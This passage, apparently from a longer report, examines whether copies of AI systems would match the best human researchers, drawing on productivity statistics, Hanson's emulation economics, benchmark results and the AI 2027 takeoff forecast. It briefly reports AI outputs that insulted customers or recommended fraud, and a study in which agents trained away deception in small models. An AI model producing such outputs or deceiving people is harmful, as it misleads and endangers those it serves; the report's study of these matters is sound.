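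The study matched pairs of academics with similar backgrounds. To measure the effect of the current job, it compared people who had trained at similarly prestigious places but now worked at departments of different rank. To measure the effect of training, it compared people who worked at similarly ranked departments but had trained at places of different prestige. The prestige of the current department predicted how much people published, but the prestige of the place where they had trained did not. Both predicted how often other scientists cited them. The working environment explained the differences in output better than selective hiring and retention did.

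This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of departments, but the academics did not get their jobs at random. A hiring committee reads reference letters and hears candidates speak, so it may spot promise that doesn't show up in the data used for matching. Some of the apparent effect of the department could therefore come from differences between the academics themselves.

In *Labor Advantages Drive the Greater Productivity of Faculty at Elite Universities* (2022), Zhang, Wapman and colleagues combined employment, publication and survey records for 78,802 academics at 262 American universities. Academics at more prestigious universities led larger groups of paid doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and published more as a result. The effect appeared mainly in fields where group leaders usually publish with their groups.

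Two checks by Zhang and colleagues count against the idea that the elite academics were simply more talented. On papers without group members, academics at prestigious universities published little more than others. The students and postdoctoral researchers at those universities were not much more productive individually either. If talent explained the gap, there should be a clear difference in both comparisons. However, talented professors may attract students and money more easily, so group size may partly reflect talent.

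Suppose two equally able professors each put their name on one paper a year for every member of their group. If one has ten members and the other four, the first will publish 2.5 times as many papers. An AI system that matched the first professor would not also supply the labour of the ten group members. Its owner could run more copies to do their work, but forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland already count copies separately. A forecaster who also included the group's work in the performance gap would count the same labour twice.

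For this reason, the top 1%'s ratio of 3.1 for Q is a better starting point than their ratio of 7.2 for career citations. Q describes the impact of a researcher's typical paper, so it leaves out much of the advantage of having more people to help. It probably also leaves out some personal differences, because people vary in how hard and how fast they work. Daniel and Todd cite a study of 568 biologists, chemists and physicists in which a measure of commitment to work correlated with number of publications and a measure of originality correlated with citations.

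A researcher's Q can be stable even though the department matters. Someone who gets a post at a prestigious university early on may spend the rest of their career there or at similar universities. The benefits of good colleagues and equipment would then last as long as a personal trait, so comparing the first and second halves of the career would not show which was responsible.

### Citations and credit for being first

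Even when a gap in citations comes from the researchers themselves, it can be larger than the gap in what they contribute. An author who needs a reference for a standard point usually cites one or two well-known papers, not every suitable one. If one paper is slightly clearer than another and most authors choose it, it may end up with ten times the citations. The gap then widens as other authors copy references from existing lists. Reference lists also have limited room, as the singles chart does.

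Giving credit to whoever publishes first has a similar effect. Suppose two teams are about to solve the same problem and one publishes a month before the other. The first team gets most of the recognition and may be the only one to win prizes, but without it the world would have waited only one more month for the answer.

Collaboration adds another distortion when everyone on a large team receives full credit for the same paper. Sinatra and colleagues checked this by dividing the credit among each paper's authors, and their model still fitted after small changes to its parameters. Citations can also understate a scientist's contribution rather than exaggerate it. Scientists may use a basic method for decades without citing the person who invented it, and some discoveries might have taken many years without the person who made them.

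There is no standard correction for any of this. The survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland doesn't use citations as a measure, but it depends on the judgment of its respondents.

### What a copy would keep

Suppose a researcher has produced ten times the median, output is lognormally distributed, and luck accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of output. The researcher's lasting advantage is then probably much less than tenfold, because people at the top of a ranking have usually had better luck than most, and that luck will not repeat reliably. Statisticians call the resulting drop towards the average regression to the mean.

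The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the ratio to a logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30.
2. Keep the half that does not come from luck, which is 1.15.
3. Convert back. The number e raised to the power 1.15 is about 3.2, the square root of 10.

An AI system equal to this researcher in every lasting respect could therefore expect to produce about 3.2 times the median, not 10 times. In general,

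expected lasting advantage = observed ratio raised to the power of the lasting share

where the lasting share is the fraction of the log variance that does not come from luck. This gives a central estimate, and a particular researcher might turn out to be better or worse. It also assumes that luck is independent of ability.

The lasting share grows with the amount of work observed. In the figures from Sinatra and colleagues, it is 18% for the citations of one paper, so a researcher whose paper has ten times the median citations has an expected Q of 1.5 times the median. The share reaches half for the average log citations of four or five papers. For citations over a whole career it is more than 90%, so a tenfold lead in citations implies an expected lead in Q of a little over eightfold.

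Part of a researcher's lasting advantage may come from their department. If colleagues, staff and equipment accounted for half of the lasting variance in the example, the personal share would be a quarter of the total, and the expected personal advantage would fall from 3.2 to 1.8 times the median. The studies of academic environment do not show the true fraction, so 1.8 is only an illustration.

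The copying argument requires a comparison with the mean, which reduces the original tenfold lead to about sixfold if the σ of observed output is 1. Removing luck lowers it to about 2.5 times the mean, and also removing the half attributed to the department lowers it to about 1.6 times.

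## Why would every copy perform like the best?

Every copy of a program can do what the original can, so if an AI system matched the best person at a job, every copy would too. But the system may match that person at only part of the job, it may cost too much to run for most tasks, and copies don't automatically share what they learn.

### From scanned brains to AI engineers

The economist Robin Hanson made the copying argument about people decades before today's AI systems. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. In one of his examples, a contract lawyer who has become software agrees to let others copy her. Each copy borrows money for its hardware and repays it from its earnings, and none needs to be raised or trained in law. If even a few lawyers accept such offers, the copying continues until wages fall to the lowest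 that any of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extended this to a whole economy of brain emulations, or "ems". In his scenario, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, so the typical worker is about as exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state. Hanson assumes that emulations arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability, and that engineers will understand brains too poorly to make more than limited tweaks to them. An employer who wants better ems must therefore scan better people or train the ems better.

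In Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the book's paperback edition, Hanson estimated that the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person and a little over 3% more productive than the second best. He used the observed lognormal distribution of wages and the fact that the highest of 10 billion random draws from a bell curve is on average 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

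The first of these results depends heavily on the assumed spread. Hanson's figures imply a σ of about 0.235, between the values that Hunter and colleagues' data imply for low- and medium-complexity jobs. Their figure for high-complexity jobs would make the best person about 18 times as productive as the median if a lognormal curve held that far out, but nobody has been able to check whether it does. Hanson's other result is more useful because it means an employer doesn't need to find the very best person. On his curve, the thousandth-best person in the world produces three quarters as much as the best.

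Employers might not want copies of the most able person. Writing on Econlib in 2016 about Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Whoever pays for the copies will choose the ones that earn the most after costs, and obedience might matter as much as talent.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman added that an employer could copy a person's best moment as well as the best person. People work worse when they are tired, bored or distracted, so he suggested saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the state in which it worked best, and starting a fresh copy from that state for every short task. He thought this might increase productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Copies of a programmer who had a good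 day would benefit from any rest or concentration that contributed to it, but they wouldn't repeat the result if the programmer did well only because the bug was easy.

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI in general. He said that forecasters should take "the most skilful and productive humans" as a lower bound, rather than picturing average human productivity. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. A system that did $100-an-hour work for all 8,760 hours of the year would do work worth $876,000 at today's wages. Shulman estimated that if computers became as energy-efficient as brains, the energy available on Earth could support 50,000 such systems for every living person.

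Only part of that value comes from matching top professionals. A full-time employee works around 2,000 hours a year, so an AI system running day and night would work more than four times as many hours, even if it were no more skilled. Today's wages also reflect the scarcity of lawyers and engineers, and Hanson's example of the contract lawyer shows why those wages would fall if anyone could copy a lawyer.

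Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* sets brain emulation aside and describes a million AI engineers, descended from language models and able to do "basically anything any human can do". Patel also imagines copying successful teams whole, and replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

### Paying for expertise once

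A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Training is expensive, but it produces a file that the developer can copy for almost nothing. Each copy then costs only the computing it uses.

Because a trained system can be copied, more training is worth paying for. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it costs $100 million to teach a system everything known about one company's products and equipment. Spread over a million copies, that is $100 each. No company would spend that much on teaching one employee, and teaching a million employees separately would mean paying for the lessons a million times. *What fully automated firms will look like* therefore predicts that AI workers will have far deeper training than any employee, with the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field and detailed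 knowledge of every system the firm uses.

Firms can't copy their best workers, because skill stays with the person who has it. A company that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find that person, outbid other employers and wait while the newcomer learns the job. Companies also can't all staff themselves from the top 1% of engineers. Copying an AI system removes this limit, because every company can use copies of the same one.

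Hanson compared the economics to those of software. A developer that spends heavily on training has to charge more for a copy than the copy costs to run, or it will never recover that spending. Employers could therefore pay well above the running cost for a top-level copy, at least until a competitor trained something similar.

### Equal to the best at what?

The step from one excellent system to a million of them is fairly secure. It is harder to get the first one, and here the arguments about ems and about AI differ. A faithful emulation of a star engineer would have all the abilities that made her a star, including ones that nobody had noticed or could describe. A trained AI system has its own mixture of strengths and weaknesses, so a forecaster has to ask about each part of the job separately. (Today's systems are uneven in this way, as the next section describes.)

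Suppose an average engineer spends 10 hours on a typical feature: 5 writing code, 3 finding bugs and 2 deciding what to build. The best engineer does each part three times as fast. An AI system that matches the best engineer at writing code and finding bugs, but is only average at deciding what to build, would need 1.7 + 1 + 2 = 4.7 hours. That makes it 2.1 times as fast as the average engineer, rather than three times. If it took twice as long as the average engineer to decide what to build, it would be only 1.5 times as fast overall. Every copy would have the same weakness, so adding copies would not remove it.

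Some of a top performer's skill may also never reach the developer. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model workers who can invest in training an "AI twin", software that reproduces their own style or way of working. The twin makes the worker more productive, but could replace them if it is capable enough. A top performer whose income depends on having rare skills would therefore have good reason to keep the most valuable methods private. Developers can still train on the person's finished work, but a finished program doesn't record which designs its author rejected or why.

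### What a top-level copy costs to run

*What fully automated firms will look like* puts the cost of one more copy of a star engineer at pennies. It also suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for a single AI chief executive to simulate years of market competition and examine every line of code. Both could be true, because the cost of copying a system is separate from the cost of getting its best work. But if the best work requires that much computing, most copies will have to run on less.

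Shulman told 80,000 Hours that some tasks might need only a thousandth of the computation a human brain does, while others might justify models much larger than a brain. He added that a developer can often choose between running a large model a few times and running a small one many times.

This example uses invented figures to illustrate how a firm might decide. The firm has two systems, and an employee fixes whatever they get wrong.

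| Illustrative example | Cheap system | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per task | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Tasks done correctly | 70% | 95% |
| Average total cost per task, if a mistake costs $3 to repair | $1.00 | $2.15 |
| Average total cost per task, if a mistake costs $100 to repair | $30.10 | $7.00 |

The total cost is the computing cost plus the cost of repairing a mistake multiplied by the chance of making one. The cheap system is the better choice when a repair costs less than $7.60, so a firm might use it to sort customers' emails and keep the best system for contracts.

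If nine tasks in ten were routine, the firm's AI workforce would do 72.5% of tasks correctly on the first attempt, which is close to the cheap system's rate. The firm's decision would have been sensible, but a forecaster who used the copying argument and assumed that every copy performed like the best would have predicted 95%.

One reply is that computing gets cheaper. If the best system cost $0.50 per task, it would be worth using whenever a repair cost more than $1.60. But developers may by then offer a better and more expensive system, and the firm would face the same choice again. Another reply is that firms can use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Patel expects firms to use many distilled copies, each specialised in one role. A small model that only had to run a data centre might keep most of the large model's skill at that task at a much lower cost.

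Competition could also raise the price of computing. Shulman argued that as long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone will want to run another. In a perfectly competitive market, this continues until earnings equal the rental cost. Hanson expects almost all emulations' wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. Even though making a copy would be free, running it would then be expensive, so firms would care more about output per dollar of computing than output per copy. A brilliant system that needed ten times the hardware of a good one would have to produce ten times as much to be worth running.

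### The same weights in different posts

Two copies with identical weights are equally capable of doing a job, but they may have different information or permissions. One may work in a hospital with access to patients' records, while another has only the symptoms a caller describes over the phone. The second will make worse diagnoses, however good the weights are.

In Hanson's 1994 example, the original lawyer keeps her job and exclusive associations, while the copy starts from scratch. Hanson also noted that jobs differ and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A faster-than-human em could get through the textbooks quickly, but it would still have to wait for its human colleagues. The later section on job context covers how much of a top performer's output depends on this kind of knowledge.

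Patel answers that AI systems could merge what they learn. Written summaries or direct changes to its weights might give a central model the experience of all its copies, and new copies of that model would start with all of it. Human workers have nothing comparable. If merging worked well, it would remove much of the difference between a new copy and an experienced one.

Merging what copies learn has limits even if the engineering works. A law firm might use copies of one system to advise both a company and a rival that wants to buy it, but it could not let those copies share client information. Other information is out of date by the time it reaches the next copy, or is useful only for one customer.

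Keeping every copy fresh also conflicts with letting it learn. A copy that always starts from its best state won't remember a customer who called the day before. In *The Age of Em*, most work is done by "spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and that end or retire when the task is done. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they give up the chance to learn from the work.

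Copies also think alike, and Hanson warned that this might make a large family of them do badly in creative work. Their shared blind spots are one reason a workforce of copied top researchers may achieve less than expected.

### Is the best human a ceiling?

The doubts so far suggest that the gain from AI will be smaller than the gap between average and best human performance. But it could also be larger, because the best person at a job is rarely the best at every part of it.

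Suppose output is the product of three unrelated abilities, as with Shockley's factors, and each has a σ of 0.2. The most productive of 1,000 people would produce about 3 times the median. A system that matched the best of those people at each ability, usually three different people, would produce about 7 times the median. That is more than twice the output of the most productive person, even though the system would not surpass the best human level in any single ability. The difference would be smaller if the same people tended to excel at all three.

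An AI system could also exceed the best human ability. Shulman pointed out to 80,000 Hours that programs play chess and Go better than any human, so in those games at least there was room to improve on the best players. He also extrapolated from education, where wages roughly double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. He thought it plausible that an AI with the equivalent of a million years of education could earn 4, 8 or 16 times as much as a typical graduate degree holder, though surely not 10,000 times. The extrapolation is loose because people who stay in education differ in many other ways from those who leave.

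On some problems, greater ability improves results only slightly. Shulman's example was weather forecasting, where exponentially more computing extends local predictions by only a few days because the atmosphere is chaotic. A system far more capable than the best human forecaster might therefore produce only slightly better forecasts. He argued that his main conclusions don't require superhuman ability, only a great many copies of systems at the upper end of the human range.

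Even emulated humans might improve well beyond the people they came from. Shulman treated the benefit of always working from a peak state as a one-time multiplier and thought repeated selection could matter more. A developer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them, and use the most successful as the starting point for the next round. If performance followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 trainees would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Some of that lead would be luck, but the developer could retest new copies of the winner to see whether it was still ahead, which is impossible with a human career.

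The gap between average and best human performance therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gain. Shulman's lower bound holds only if the software is as good as the most productive people at the whole job and firms choose to run it at that level everywhere.

A firm can gain from AI workers that are worse than its average employee. If ten copies cost as much as one employee and each produces 80% as much, the firm gets eight times the output for the same money, though average performance per worker falls. This gain comes entirely from the low price of the copies, so it would be just as large if the best human were no better than the average one.

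## Do today's AI systems perform like the best people?

Today's AI systems match the best people on some set problems. In July 2026, two AI systems reportedly earned full marks in a mathematics contest where only seven of 666 human contestants did. Anthropic's best model has also sped up a piece of training code far more than a skilled researcher could in a working day. But in open-ended research, where nobody supplies a score to aim at, AI agents still fall short of good professionals, and there is no good evidence yet that any AI system can do the whole job of a top performer.

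Some results compare AI with the best people in the world, others with experienced professionals, and others with interns.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42 on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). In 2024, a Google system took two to three days to solve four of that year's six problems. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five.

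The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that nobody helped its model and that its solutions went to the organisers for marking. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers marked only these two entries. An investor, Deedy Das, claimed perfect scores for four more systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked those solutions. The two Chinese results are therefore better evidence, although the companies announced them, not the organisers.

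The comparison is with the world's best school pupils, who are under 20 and not yet established mathematicians. Seven of 666 contestants is about the top 1%. The exam's maximum score is 42, so a system that reaches it might be level with those seven pupils or far ahead of them.

Agarwal and Gaulé found that a high Olympiad score predicts a productive research career in people. It may not predict research ability in AI. A teenager who scores a perfect 42 probably also has curiosity and persistence, which the exam doesn't measure but which help in research. A company can train a system to solve contest problems without giving it any of the other qualities that usually accompany a high score in people.

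### Office work with a clear brief

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on ordinary professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on work they had done in their own jobs. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI required a record of promotion and recognition. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

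For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's without knowing which was which. They spent more than an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from 2025. The graders judged its work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time.

*Evaluating GDPVal, OpenAI's Eval for Economic Value*, an episode of the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin's podcast Justified Posteriors, calls this a win rate, but it includes ties. Two equally good professionals would each win half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, so each one's wins and ties together would come to more than 50%. Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly worse than the experienced professionals. That model is now old, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores rose roughly linearly across OpenAI's successive models, so current systems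 have probably passed the professionals on this test.

Even a very high score would not show that a system equals the best people in these occupations. OpenAI chose people with good careers, who are probably better than average, but it didn't look for the top 1%. The score also measures only how often the AI wins, so a system that was slightly better every time could score as well as one whose work was worth ten times as much.

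The graders' disagreements blur the result further. Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume that every grader has the same chance of spotting the better piece of work, that chance is about 82%. A system whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of the time. (Graders would probably agree more often if the difference in quality were large.)

The score also doesn't reflect how bad the losses are. According to Justified Posteriors, 2.7% of the AI's losses were due to a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. The score counts each of these the same as a loss due to a badly formatted slide, but for an employer, one catastrophic error could outweigh many small wins.

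GDPval also leaves out most job context. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people, and they put everything the AI needed to know into the request. Models performed worse when given less context. Fradkin argues that much office work consists of reaching agreement in meetings, which a test of finished documents can't measure. After reading the paper, he and Benzell raised their estimate of the share of comparisons AI would win from about 10% to 25–30%, but they still doubted the published figure.

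### Making code run faster

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

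The size of the model's lead over the researcher depends on how it is measured. The model's 52-fold speed-up is 13 times the researcher's 4-fold speed-up. But if the original code takes 100 minutes to run, the researcher's version takes 25 minutes and the model's takes about 2. The researcher then saves 75 minutes and the model saves 98, only 1.3 times as much. Neither ratio shows how much more the model would produce in a researcher's job. Anthropic warns that the speed-up multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up.

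These are Anthropic's own figures, and they compare the model with a skilled researcher who has at most a working day. Anthropic gives no figure for the best human specialist, or for anyone given a month. The model's lead is large enough to suggest that it would beat most professionals at this task, but it is less certain that it would beat the best.

### Research with a score to improve

AI agents can also do well at research if someone else has defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small AI models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and saw how each scored on several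 benchmarks (standard tests).

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. However, a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, so an idea could improve some of them and still score zero.

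The size of the AI's lead depends on whether it is compared with the average researcher or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, averaged over several runs. Six human proposals closed 20% on average, about a quarter as much. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal must then have closed around 65–70% of the gap, which means it shared most of the AI's lead over the average proposal.

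The humans also had far fewer attempts. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while each researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results and could not revise it. If the 150 AI methods and six human ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of all 156 would still be an AI method 96% of the time. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Being able to try 150 methods is a real advantage, but it comes from the agents' speed and number, not from greater competence.

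Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results, a finding that is harder to explain by the number of attempts. On problems like these, with benchmarks to guide the work, the agents apparently didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start.

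Anthropic also compared Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a researcher, with the company's own production methods. It gave Sonnet 5 a version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic's staff are a much stronger comparison group than researchers with eight hours and no chance to revise. But the scores cover only the ten behaviours in the study, and the released model also had to behave well in many other ways.

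AI agents had an even larger lead over people in an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The task was to train a strong AI model using only the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic reports that two human researchers, working for about a week, closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while AI agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working a 40-hour week. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

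### Research without a score

Many research questions come with no benchmark, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions of this kind, using two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the agent the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

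The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

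But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had dropped hypotheses too soon, after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data sets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect when a model's data had changed, failed, and concluded that no signal inside the model could help. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

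Shockley's list includes both knowing when to stop and learning from criticism. If he was right that the factors multiply, excellent engineering can't make up for weakness in them.

Bias may explain part of the result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers.

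Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models might do better. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings, although that agent found realistic data. Kirgis and colleagues could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. The comparison group was researchers who could write a good conference submission, a lower standard than the best in the field.

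Anthropic has tried to measure a smaller part of research taste, the choice of what to do next. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful approach, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

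These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to research in general, the model would do better than the researcher at least half the time only if fewer than about a third of the researcher's choices were good. This calculation slightly understates the model's performance, because making the same good choice as the researcher doesn't count as doing better.

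### Everyday work at the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most experience of using AI agents for real research, and both publish their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His comparison is with interns, who are near the start of their careers.

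Over the previous six months, the agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks, so the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. High-level planning made up very little of their output, and people still set the research priorities and judged the results. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI hopes to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

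Anthropic's figures are more favourable. It reports that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, although another copy of Claude graded the sessions. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and many staff think this code is now about as good as their human colleagues' code. That suggests Claude matches the typical engineer at a selective company, which is a high standard but below that of the best engineers there.

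The same essay reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, a job few people would have finished. The engineer in charge estimated that it would have taken a person four years. That is only one person's estimate, and the work suited a system that can read large amounts of unfamiliar code quickly. The example shows that AI can far exceed an ordinary professional's output on one part of a job while people at the company still decide which work is worth doing.

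### Which claim does each result support?

The opening section distinguished between AI matching the best person on a test, in a whole job, and in raising the output of a field. The Olympiad result supports the claim that AI matches the best school pupils on a test. The training-code result probably supports the same claim for specialists, but confirming this would require a figure for the best human specialist.

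None of the results supports the second claim. To test it, an employer would have to give an AI system the same responsibilities as one of its top performers and compare their output over several months. The closest evidence comes from the laboratories' own staff, who still direct the work and often have to step in.

The third claim would need evidence that a field advances faster because of AI. OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to increase by less than either of these because research has many other bottlenecks.

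| Result | Human comparison group | Who judged the work | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2026 | Best school pupils in the world | The organisers, according to Jurnalul | Equal to the best pupils on a test |
| GDPval, 2025 results | Experienced professionals | Other professionals, in a study by OpenAI | Slightly below experienced professionals on a test |
| Training code, 2026 | A skilled researcher with four to eight hours | Automatic checks run by Anthropic | Better than a skilled researcher on a test |
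| Correcting bad behaviour in AI models | 28 researchers with 2.5 years in AI safety on average | Benchmarks, in a study by Chen and colleagues | Better than these researchers on a test, with many more attempts |
| Open research questions | Authors of submissions to a leading conference | The same authors | Below good professionals on a research project |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | A person who would need four to eight hours | An AI classifier run by OpenAI | Able to do parts of a job, often with human help |

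## How do forecasters turn the gap into a speed-up of AI research?

Forecasters ask AI researchers how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher, then multiply the answer by estimates for the speed and number of AI workers. In the best-known calculation, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the gap contributes a factor of 2.5 to a total speed-up of about 25. A penalty for using near-identical copies cancels most of that contribution. Their later model implies that the gap contributes a factor of about 3.4. Both figures depend heavily on the opinions of a few people.

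### The AI 2027 calculation

*Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, accompanies AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. For AI researchers to count as superhuman in the forecast, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of them as it has staff, each 30 times as fast as its best staff, on 5% of its computing power. They must also cover the specialities of other top researchers, so copies of one brilliant specialist would not qualify. With the computing power that Kokotajlo and Lifland project for 2027, OpenBrain would have the equivalent of 50,000 superhuman AI researchers.

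To estimate the progress multiplier, the forecasters start with OpenBrain's human staff and change one thing at a time. The running totals below come from multiplying their central figures.

| Change | Effect on the pace of research | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | × 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | × 3 | 21 |
| Everyone is as competent as the best researcher | × 2.5 | 52.5 |
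| The workers are mostly copies of one another | × about 0.5 | about 26 |

The factor of 3 for extra workers is a guess based on brainstorming what they could do, such as monitoring experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. The last line is about shared blind spots, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call it a wild guess. They put its lower bound at 0.25 in a table and 0.28 in the text, with an upper bound of 0.95. The geometric mean of the bounds is about 0.5 either way, so the discrepancy hardly matters. A simulation that draws each factor from its range gives a median of 26 and a 90% range of 8 to 139.

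In the first two lines, competence stays the same, and 900 times as much labour makes research go 21 times as fast. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies this speed-up by 2.5, but making them all copies of that researcher roughly halves it. Replacing the actual staff with copies of the best therefore multiplies the speed-up by only about 1.25. A forecaster who thought the best researcher was no better than the rest, and kept the variety of the original staff, would still predict a 21-fold speed-up.

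Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on a 25-fold speed-up and use it to estimate how long each stage would take. They guess that people without AI help would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At 25 times the speed, that would take about nine months. Because the speed-up keeps growing, their simulation gives a median of about four months. In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan (2026) that the method's biggest weakness was the estimate of how long people would need, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about it.

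### Why 30 times the speed gives only 7 times the progress

Researchers need computing power for their experiments. If they think 30 times as fast but have the same machines, they have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to estimate how much this would slow the researchers down.

In one poll, on Slack, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 0.6 times their present speed, and the answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. In the other poll, on Twitter, 185 people were asked what they could do with ten times as much computing power, and nearly 37% said they would work more than twice as fast.

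Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that the people on Slack needed less computing than researchers at the leading AI companies do, so they lowered 0.6 to 0.4. They then extended the figure from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one:

pace with a thirtieth of the computing = 0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

They mistakenly print the result as 0.22. Multiplying that by 30 gives 6.6, which they round to 7, while the correct figure gives 7.7. This error matters much less than the choice of 0.4. The factor would be 14 with the median answer of 0.6, and 2.8 with the lowest answer of 0.2.

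The two forecasters also disagreed about the 7. Lifland would have raised it to about 10, because AI workers don't sleep and so gain more than a factor of 30 over people. Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7, partly because the polls had covered only a tenfold change.

### Interviews with five researchers

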